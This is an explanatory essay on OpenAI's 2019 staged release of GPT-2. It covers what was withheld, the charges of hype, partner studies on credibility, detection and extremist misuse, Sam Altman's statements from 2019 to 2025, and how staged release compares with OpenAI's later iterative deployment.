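# Sam Altman on OpenAI's 2019 staged release of GPT-2

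## What did OpenAI hold back in 2019, and what happened before it released the full model?

GPT-2 is a text-generating AI model that OpenAI, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI built it in four sizes but at first published only the smallest, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. It released the others in stages, finishing that November. Some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became its chief executive in March 2019. He defended the staged release that year, and in 2025 said that he regretted some of the language used.

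### The model

GPT-2 writes by predicting the next word of a text, adding it, and predicting again, and it can produce whole pages this way. In training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions fit a large body of text. The largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced the model, explains that the researchers collected the text from 8 million web pages by following links that users of the website Reddit had posted and other users had rated well. GPT-2 used the same method as an earlier OpenAI model called GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

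The scale let GPT-2 stay on a subject for a page or more and attempt tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. VentureBeat reported that it beat the previous best results on seven of eight language tests without training on them. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. It was still far behind specialised systems at translation and summarising.

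Most of the attention went to the model's writing. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, printed a sample that began with two human-written sentences about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati. The model wrote the rest of the news story, including quotations from a fictitious energy secretary. OpenAI said the model produced samples of this quality about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones. It also admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

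### What OpenAI withheld, and what it said about the decision

OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models. Weights are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without its maker. OpenAI released the smallest model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper.

The announcement named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People could already do all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap.

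OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first. The delay would also give the field time to discuss when to publish such work, as biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had long done. OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months.

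Newspapers put it more strongly. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, wrote in both the headline and the first sentence that OpenAI considered the generator too dangerous to release, but none of the passages he quoted from OpenAI contains that judgement. A day later, Kahn stayed closer to the original, reporting that OpenAI had held back the most powerful versions because people might use them for disinformation.

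None of the posts OpenAI published about GPT-2 in 2019 contains the phrase "too dangerous to release". Its policy director, Jack Clark, also used milder language in interviews. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quotes him as "not sounding the alarm" yet, though he thought two or three more years of progress might change that. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Clark estimated that the technology would take "one or two years" to become usable for propaganda, and added, "We're trying to get ahead of this." According to The Next Web, OpenAI said on the record that it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it was unsure whether the model was safe and was more concerned about text generators in general.

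The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, which presented OpenAI's uncertainty as a finding. But OpenAI made that mistake easy. It briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that The Next Web complained mixed news of one model with the ethics of releasing models in general. It also gave a few outlets a demonstration version, according to Fortune (2025), and critics saw all this as marketing. When the full model came out, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), although it had earlier published an article explaining that the claim was untrue.

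### The four releases, and Altman's position at each

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Altman's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first reported as 117 million) | 8% | Co-founder, not yet chief executive |
| May | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) | about a quarter | Chief executive |
| August | 774 million (first reported as 762 million) | half | Chief executive |
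| November | 1.5 billion | all | Chief executive |

OpenAI later called this sequence a "staged release", meaning that it would publish larger and larger versions of a model over time and check for harm between steps. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) dates the term to May and describes it as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. OpenAI's own posts support this. The term first appears, with a definition, in an update that OpenAI added to the February announcement in May. The original text has no schedule and no promise of a larger model, so a reader in February could not have distinguished the decision from a refusal to release one.

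*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the full report OpenAI published with the last model, describes the February release as the first step of a staged process. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) likewise presents GPT-2 as a staged release over nine months. The release did happen in stages, but these later accounts reveal little about what OpenAI had decided in February.

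Each stage made the model's weights permanently public. The alternative, API access, lets people use a model through its maker's servers, where the maker can monitor, limit or withdraw that use. OpenAI did not offer the public API access to GPT-2, but it let a few research partners work with the larger models early, either by giving them a copy under a legal agreement or through what Solaiman and colleagues call a "secure sampling interface".

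Altman's part in the February decision is hard to establish. He and Elon Musk were the original co-chairs of OpenAI's board, according to Newsday, but in February 2019 his main post was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported on 8 March that he was leaving that post to spend more time on artificial intelligence. Later that month OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and listed him as its chief executive, with Greg Brockman as chairman and chief technology officer. The GPT-2 announcement has seven authors, including Clark and Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic. Altman is neither an author nor among the people thanked for comments on drafts, though as a co-founder he may still have had a say. The releases of May, August and November all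 came after he took charge.

### What the tests found

Researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. The standard agreement required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and allowed OpenAI to block publication on safety grounds. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-authored the final report. Their results are therefore not fully independent of OpenAI, although some were unwelcome to the company.

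Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first test, they used each size of the model to generate 20 continuations of a real *New York Times* article and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles.

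Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picked stories, because hand-picking shows a model at its best. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed that the stories made no sense (one story described two past nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea), but Solaiman and colleagues report that none suspected a non-human author.

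The second study used a single news topic, and the researchers tested the models one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random, so small differences mean little. OpenAI still gave the narrow gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. That reasoning holds for the last step, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public and the full model seemed to add little, but it does not show that the 774-million-parameter model had been safe to publish. In the August post releasing that model, OpenAI had written that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

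OpenAI's researchers built programs to tell GPT-2's text from human writing and tested them on sets where guessing would be right half the time. A simple program that counted words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when the model could choose only among the 40 most likely next words, a common setting that makes the prose more predictable. The best detector, which the researchers adapted from an existing language model called RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2. But its accuracy depended on how the model chose its words. In some cases, a detector trained on text produced by one method was barely better than chance on text produced by another.

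Even 95% accuracy is low for a website that has to check everything its users post. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector errs on 5% of both machine and human posts, it will catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more, and advised platforms to combine detectors with human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

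At Middlebury's centre on terrorism, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie further trained four versions of GPT-2, each on a different collection of extremist writing: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist texts and Marxist-Leninist texts. They used each version to generate about 50 passages, all opening with the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. They then compared the most distinctive words in each set and found that software could largely sort the passages by ideology. The passages reproduced the vocabulary and themes of the training texts, though occasionally one argued against the ideology its model was trained on.

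The team also ran the passages through Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover missed most of the adapted models' output, but it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be suspicious. The study showed that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda in bulk. The team had not yet tested whether the passages would persuade readers.

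To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials. Solaiman and colleagues report that people on these forums discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding. They attribute this discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and say it had declined by mid-May. They found a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out.

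This evidence is limited. Monitoring forums can reveal amateurs, but the report concedes that this would probably miss criminal groups and governments, several of which had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, so OpenAI could learn little about the full model from the lack of visible misuse.

### Outside copies and the final release

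By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version with free computing time from Google and announced that he would publish it on 1 July. He invited people to talk him out of it, and after hearing from OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to publish. He still stood by most of his original arguments, but he had come to think that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built a truly dangerous system. His decision was mostly symbolic, since his copy had turned out weaker than even the smallest official model.

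Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available for detecting text generated by such models.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. By then other developers had published larger ones, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, since OpenAI had already described the method and motivated people could repeat it. The findings on detection and extremist use were not reassuring. OpenAI justified the release by citing the small gain in credibility over the August model, the absence of visible misuse and the useful things people had built with the smaller versions, such as code-completion tools. It added that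 it had kept to its remaining steps despite the larger models so that other developers would have one complete staged release to study.

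## How did Altman explain the decision, and how did he answer the charge of hype?

There is little public record of what Altman said about GPT-2 in 2019. The main source is an on-stage interview he gave to TechCrunch editor Connie Loizos soon after he became OpenAI's chief executive, which she recalled in a December 2022 article about ChatGPT. By her account, Altman said that OpenAI was "going to have to not release research" because it was so powerful. When she asked whether OpenAI was fear-mongering, he talked about the danger of building something that improves exponentially while ignoring its effects on society.

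That is a defence of caution in general, not a reason to think that GPT-2 itself was dangerous, and her article includes only fragments of his answers. Altman also spoke at TechCrunch's Disrupt conference that October. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, reported his remarks there on fundraising, Microsoft's investment and the difficulty of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do), but none on GPT-2. Altman's earliest full explanation on record dates from February 2020, three months after OpenAI released the whole model.

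### The explanation of February 2020

Altman explained the decision at the Big Compute conference in San Francisco, in an interview with Shawn Hansen of the cloud-computing company Rescale. In the transcript, Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, Hansen said that OpenAI had unveiled GPT-2 without completely putting it in the public domain. Altman corrected him, saying that OpenAI had put it out, in "a sort of staggered release". He told the audience to expect more releases like it.

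Altman said OpenAI wanted to give the world "a heads up" about technology that it considers "probably safe to release" but expects to become unsafe as developers train larger versions with more computing power. People had learned to distrust photographs because of Photoshop, he said, but most still trusted text, press releases and news. He added that convincing fake videos of world leaders were not far off. He guessed that leaders would eventually sign their speeches cryptographically so that anyone could check that a recording was genuine. Until then, he said, people needed time to adapt, and OpenAI had wanted to alert both policymakers and ordinary internet users.

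In February 2019, OpenAI gave a slightly different reason, the risk that people would misuse GPT-2 itself. A year later, Altman treated GPT-2 as an example of something probably safe. He may have been less confident before the release, since by 2020 he knew that nine months of monitoring had found no clear misuse.

### Did the warning require withholding the model?

If the danger lies in later and larger models, the public needs to hear where the technology is heading, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had to withhold the current model's weights. It could have published GPT-2 with the same warning, or kept the weights and put up a website where anyone could type an opening sentence and see what the model wrote next. The website would have taught people more than a page of selected samples. Some visitors would have misused it, but OpenAI could have limited how much text each of them generated.

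Altman's Photoshop example complicates his case, because a critic had already used it to argue for releasing the model. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient shortly after the announcement, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang separated "destructive" technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from "deceptive" ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against a bomb, since knowing about it gives no protection, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did little damage because everyone had heard of it and schoolchildren could use it. If Zhang is right, wide access would itself give people the heads-up that Altman wanted. Zhang did accept a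 short delay before releasing a model like GPT-2, and advised OpenAI to commit to a date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered him in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people inform one another mostly through words, with pictures as support, so a general distrust of text would do far more harm than a distrust of pictures. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. He cited the fake public comments in favour of ending net neutrality in the United States, which could be identified because their formats were nearly identical. A model like GPT-2 could make every comment different at almost no cost.

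Zelikman also argued, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", that a warning might need to be backed by a refusal to release the model at all. He thought a promise to release it once better laws existed would sound like a threat and move people less. Refusing would also get researchers and lawmakers arguing about the rules while the stakes were still fairly low.

He was right that a refusal attracts attention. According to a review of 2019 published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the GPT-2 decision started the year's most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance, a debate on when to publish AI research. The review adds that the decision drew more attention than the model's writing did. However, The Next Web complained that researchers spent much of the time arguing about exaggerated press coverage when they could have been discussing fake text and how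 to detect it. Withholding the model seems to have drawn more attention to the warning but also made it harder to understand.

OpenAI's Jack Clark gave a better argument for withholding. He told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Unlike a warning, this kind of practice requires holding something back. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, partly agreed. She thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to achieve much, but that it might set a useful precedent. Altman did not use this argument at Big Compute, though his promise of more such releases is consistent with it.

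### What critics meant by hype

Critics used the word "hype" for several complaints, and some of these have held up much better than others.

One criticism was that GPT-2 was nothing special. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the affair in a post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. The text carried by Zeus News describes a "puffy press release" about a language model, after which the world "promptly lost its mind". The linguist Mark Liberman doubted that the model was good enough to be dangerous and warned against judging a system by its demonstrations. New Savanna's *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* (2019) quotes his suspicion that malicious fakes written by GPT-2 would routinely contain mistakes about how the world works. Zhang found such a mistake in OpenAI's own showpiece, a story about English-speaking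 unicorns that have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed that the model was mainly a larger version of an earlier one, but thought his academic colleagues were missing the point. He wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He also wrote that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all, and that people had ignored his warnings about language models until OpenAI showed them one.

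Zelikman answered with test results using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower scores are better. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word can be guessed only from the wider context, people score roughly 1 to 2. The previous best system had scored 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the score only slightly, from 18.3 to 17.48, but the older system had trained specifically on those articles and GPT-2 had not.

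A more serious complaint was that OpenAI kept the model secret to get publicity. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher that he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of its own text generator, Grover.

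Others objected that withholding the model hurt research and prevented little harm. Zhang argued that researchers progress quickly because they can build on each other's models and check each other's claims, and he feared other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy.

Howard estimated how long the secrecy would delay other organisations. The previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 chips for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He concluded that others would need at least a couple of months to catch up, and he welcomed the delay. In computer security, people who find a flaw normally let others prepare before they publish the details, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that practice. But he thought the most likely attacker was a foreign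 government, which could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. On whether OpenAI should release the model, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

### Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 Altman was still defending the decision. On her podcast On with Kara Swisher, the journalist suggested that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for secrecy and was really concerned about competition. Altman replied that OpenAI had made many safety decisions that people ridiculed at the time and later came to appreciate. His example was withholding the weights of "early versions of GPT", or releasing them gradually, so that people had time to adapt. "I totally stand by that decision," he said. OpenAI had released GPT-4 without its weights earlier that month, so he was using the old decision to support a new, much stricter one.

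Altman's tone had changed two years later, when Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, asked him in March 2025 about the events of 2019. Thompson grouped the GPT-2 decision with the creation of the for-profit arm and the money from Microsoft as possible breaches of OpenAI's original vision. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that these were different matters. He said some people had been very concerned about GPT-2, and that "probably the model was totally safe, but we didn't know". OpenAI had something new and powerful, he said, and wanted society to come along with it. He added, "I totally regret some of the language we used," and said he understood why people had called it "hype and fear-mongering", but that this was "truly not the intention".

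Altman was apologising for the wording, but he didn't say which words he meant. Critics most often quote "too dangerous to release", but that phrase came from newspapers, so he may have meant OpenAI's list of possible misuses or the way it briefed reporters. When he described the model as probably safe, he was repeating a view he had given at Big Compute in 2020.

Altman did not say that OpenAI should have published the weights in February 2019. A few weeks before Thompson raised GPT-2 with him, he had answered a Reddit question about releasing model weights by saying that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison 2025). That was a large change from 2023, when he told Swisher that OpenAI's mistake was its original openness. But his Reddit answer was about OpenAI's policy in general, and he did not apply it to GPT-2 when he spoke to Thompson.

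Altman also seemed to distance himself from the decision. He said "we" when he expressed regret about the language, but he credited "the people who made those decisions" with great intentions. That distance may be fair for February 2019, but it is less so for the three later releases, which OpenAI made under his leadership.

The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed more than 260 people for her book *Empire of AI* (2025), told Big Think that GPT-2 caused the first clash between two camps at OpenAI. She calls them "doomers", who feared that AI might kill everyone, and "boomers", who expected it to do enormous good. She said the doomers led the decision to withhold GPT-2 because they wanted time to make such models safer. The boomers disagreed with the decision and resented sharing the blame for it. Her account fits Altman's remark that "some people" were very concerned, but she does not say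 in that interview where he stood on GPT-2.

### How well the charge holds up

Of the criticisms, the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special has held up least well. Altman told Swisher that the model was "still weak in a lot of ways", but that OpenAI could already see how predictably its systems improved with more computing power and data. He thought "this can go very, very far". Clark (2024) similarly recalls in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, that when the team looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors they could build by making it larger. Both men were speaking with hindsight, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT did come from scaling up the same approach. Zhang also softened his criticism of the samples. He had linked to the wrong page of unselected GPT-2 text, and after OpenAI's Alec Radford corrected him, he acknowledged that the right samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

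The same foresight gave OpenAI a reason to want attention. It believed it had found a method that would keep improving as long as it could pay for more computers, and it set up its for-profit arm the month after the announcement. Publicity was useful to OpenAI, but that doesn't show that it withheld the model to get publicity, and the better evidence suggests it didn't. Hao, one of the company's harshest critics, says she at first took the talk of doom and salvation for rhetoric. She changed her mind after meeting people whose voices shook when they spoke about AI killing their families. She still thinks that such fears, though sincere, help OpenAI justify keeping tight control of the technology.

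Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI handled the release as it did to make the public and policymakers take notice, so it did want attention. He can still reasonably deny that OpenAI set out to exaggerate what GPT-2 could do. That denial was harder to believe because OpenAI gave journalists an early look at the model while most researchers had none.

The complaint that withholding prevented little harm has held up best, and Clark himself now makes much of the case for it. By 2024 he was working at Anthropic, and he wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later and with far better systems. He also thought the effects were less serious than the team had expected. OpenAI had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", when few groups had comparable skills. Misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use.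 The team also failed to foresee what Clark considered the most disruptive use so far, the mass production of low-grade web pages to earn money.

Clark also regrets the lack of evidence. OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news, but it had warned about impersonation without running any experiments on it. He suspects that the secrecy backfired, because other developers built and published similar models partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He also doubts that secrecy would have worked for long, because the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell, by his rough estimate, from $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 to between $250 and $500 five years later.

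Clark was judging his own work, which makes his criticism more credible, though he was also using it to argue against strict AI regulation in 2024. His criticism counts more against the February 2019 announcement than against Altman's later explanation. In the announcement, OpenAI tied specific misuses to GPT-2 and was wrong about when they would arrive. Altman said only that some later model would be dangerous and that people should have notice. His forecast has proved better, but it was also easier to make, because it set no date and would have applied equally well to a model that OpenAI had published in full.

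## Did GPT-2 begin OpenAI's iterative deployment, or was it a different approach?

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing AI systems to the public early, watching how people use them, and applying the lessons to later releases. Altman has defended it with much the same argument he used for GPT-2, that people need time to adapt. But in March 2025 OpenAI published a document that contrasts this policy with its approach to GPT-2 and traces the GPT-2 decision to beliefs the company has since given up. A former employee who had helped plan the GPT-2 release accused OpenAI of rewriting history.

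### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, on its own servers and let developers and researchers use the model through an API from June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company assessed the risks before a launch and began with a small group of users. It tested riskier uses with a few customers, reviewed what people wanted to build, and limited how much text users could generate and how fast. By March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list because it was confident enough that it could catch misuse.

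OpenAI had prepared mainly for misuse in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and in malicious software. It stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3, but many of them had other aims, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI also changed its mind about the risk from long texts. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts that make misleading content look popular were the greater danger. The 2019 tests of GPT-2's credibility had used news stories, so they could not have revealed the risk from short posts.

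This is decent evidence that a developer learns things from real use that it wouldn't learn in a laboratory. But it is OpenAI's own account, with few figures. Monitoring of this kind also mostly catches people who break the rules. Altman told Stratechery that copywriting was the only field where people built real businesses on GPT-3. In 2022 OpenAI conceded that fully automated copywriting could benefit its producers and still be "bad for the information ecosystem". The mass-produced web pages that Jack Clark's team had failed to foresee are a similar problem, and a customer could contribute to it without breaking any rule.

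ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By Altman's account, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and planned to launch a chatbot with it. He and some colleagues worried about releasing a chat interface and a much stronger model together. He told Stratechery that it would feel like a machine passing the Turing test to people who had seen neither. They decided to launch the chatbot with the older GPT-3.5. Most of the staff thought it wouldn't be very good, and Altman says he made the final decision.

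The public first got to use GPT-4 in February 2023, through Microsoft's search engine Bing. OpenAI had held back its best model for about six months, not much less than the nine months it took to release GPT-2 in full. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-4 hadn't been announced first, so there was no public argument about whether to withhold it.

### Altman's case for gradual release

In January 2023 Connie Loizos, the journalist who had asked Altman about fear-mongering in 2019, interviewed him at an event run by the newsletter StrictlyVC. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he says that the most responsible way to introduce AI is "very gradually", so that people, institutions and policymakers learn early what it can and can't do. The alternative was to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". His example was the path from GPT-3 to the API to ChatGPT. Schools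 were already worrying about students cheating with ChatGPT, and he thought it better to face such problems while the stakes were "still relatively low".

He also admitted that he couldn't explain why ChatGPT had surprised people. The underlying model had been available through the API for about ten months, and he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot with it. This is a problem for his argument, because if a modest improvement astonished the public after two and a half years of API access, that access had prepared hardly anyone but developers. A commenter on the transcript suggested, as a partial explanation, that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots. Those restrictions made the API safer but less effective at getting society used to the technology.

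Altman argued for iterative deployment more forcefully in a talk, Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). Asked whether OpenAI's heavy losses worried him, he replied that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" but that it was important to "ship early and often". He said OpenAI wouldn't be a very good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while everyone else walked blindfolded. Releasing imperfect products, he argued, would "let society co-evolve with the technology" and show OpenAI where its models worked and failed. He added that "AI and surprise don't go well together". He allowed that something might one day make iterative deployment a bad strategy, but did not say what. OpenAI's *Our principles* also includes the idea of co-evolution, with the caveat that it is not the company's only safety strategy.

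Altman gave the same aim for GPT-2 in February 2020, but at the time he talked about warning people. By 2024, he wanted them to learn by using the product.

The argument doesn't settle when to release a particular model, though. Society's need for time to adapt is a reason to release a model now, so that people can start adapting, but also a reason to wait until they have adapted to the last one. In January 2023 Altman said OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like", and in 2024 he said to ship early. The two statements are consistent if the steps are small and each starts well before the technology becomes dangerous.

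### How the methods differ

GPT-2 and GPT-3 show the difference between staged release and iterative deployment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025, are a useful third case because anyone can download their weights.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (from 2020) | gpt-oss (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI handed over | Weights, smallest model first | Use of a model on its servers | Weights of two models at once |
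| Who received it | Everyone at each step, with early access for research partners | A small test group, then a growing number of developers | Everyone |
| Could OpenAI withdraw it? | No, but it could hold back the next size | Yes, from one user or from all | No |
| What OpenAI could learn from | Partners' studies, public forums, projects people chose to show | Direct monitoring of use | Outside research and reports |
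| Where the process ended | Full weights public | Weights still private | Full weights public from the start |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing a larger model each time. With GPT-3, it instead gave more people access at each stage, which let it correct mistakes because it could cut off anyone it caught misusing the model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls these open and closed iterative deployment. He thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind, because the developer has better options if something goes wrong. Withdrawing a closed model still doesn't fully undo its release. He notes that competitors can learn from a model while it is available, for example by distillation (training a new model on the old one's output).

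By this reasoning, GPT-2 called for more caution than an equally capable model behind an API.

Later in the March 2025 Stratechery interview, Altman discussed returning to open weights. OpenAI had told the US government that it was worried about companies building on the freely available models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Ben Thompson asked whether the solution was for OpenAI to make its own models freely available. "Yeah, I think we should do that," Altman said, though he had no launch to announce.

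Thompson then returned to GPT-2, saying the old safety concerns seemed "quaint" and asking what purpose it served to be "precious about these releases". Altman answered that there could still be big risks in the future. He accepted that "we were too conservative in the past", but said being a little conservative "when you don't know is not a terrible thing". He also said AI was going to spread everywhere, and asked "who cares?" if the model that did something bad was OpenAI's or somebody else's. He still wanted OpenAI to be as responsible as it could.

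This argument differs from the one Altman made at Stanford. Once people download a model, OpenAI can no longer watch how they use it, so it loses much of the feedback that iterative deployment is supposed to provide. Altman argued instead that withholding a model achieves little when others offer something similar. OpenAI had reasoned the same way when it released the full GPT-2. The argument works only for a model that is no better than what is already public, so it doesn't apply to a developer that is ahead of everyone else, as OpenAI was in February 2019.

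### OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2

The dispute began with *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement by OpenAI rather than by Altman himself. In it, OpenAI writes that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare for the jump was to practise, by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI says it did this when it initially withheld GPT-2.

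OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous in this way, the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about GPT-2, co-wrote the company's final report on its release, and was the first-named author of its 2022 post on misuse. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports the objections he posted on X. Brundage praised most of the new document but said that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked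 it for its caution. He said that "none of it" had depended on AGI arriving in a jump.

The record from 2019 mostly supports him on that point. The original announcement listed misuses people might attempt with GPT-2 itself, and someone could worry about those without believing in a sudden jump. The new document's account has some basis, because Clark had defended the release as practice for AGI, but a developer can also practise for gradual progress.

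Brundage's claim that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment is still an exaggeration. OpenAI had not committed to further releases when it announced GPT-2. It also learned about the model mainly from tests and research partners, while iterative deployment relies on watching ordinary users. Brundage was defending his own work, and he described the release as it turned out rather than as OpenAI first presented it.

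### Who has to prove what?

Brundage was more worried about the future than about the history. He thought the passage on GPT-2 set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them. Without such evidence, a company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

In February 2019 OpenAI treated its uncertainty about whether GPT-2 was safe as a reason to wait, but under the rule Brundage describes, that uncertainty would be a reason to release. OpenAI's document as a whole is less one-sided than that rule. OpenAI writes that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it may limit some future systems to trusted users, or release only the tools an AI has developed, not the AI itself. It also says that anyone sharing the weights of more capable models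 should consider how a malicious person could modify them, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. But in the passage on GPT-2, OpenAI attributes an actual case of acting early to outdated beliefs, so Brundage's concern is reasonable.

*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* makes a similar complaint. The essay, by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that a company building something it thinks could cause extinction must show that it won't. It also questions whether progress is safe because it is continuous. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, but a predictable trend can still be very fast. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's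 is from the 1500s. If the changes come that quickly, society may have little time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

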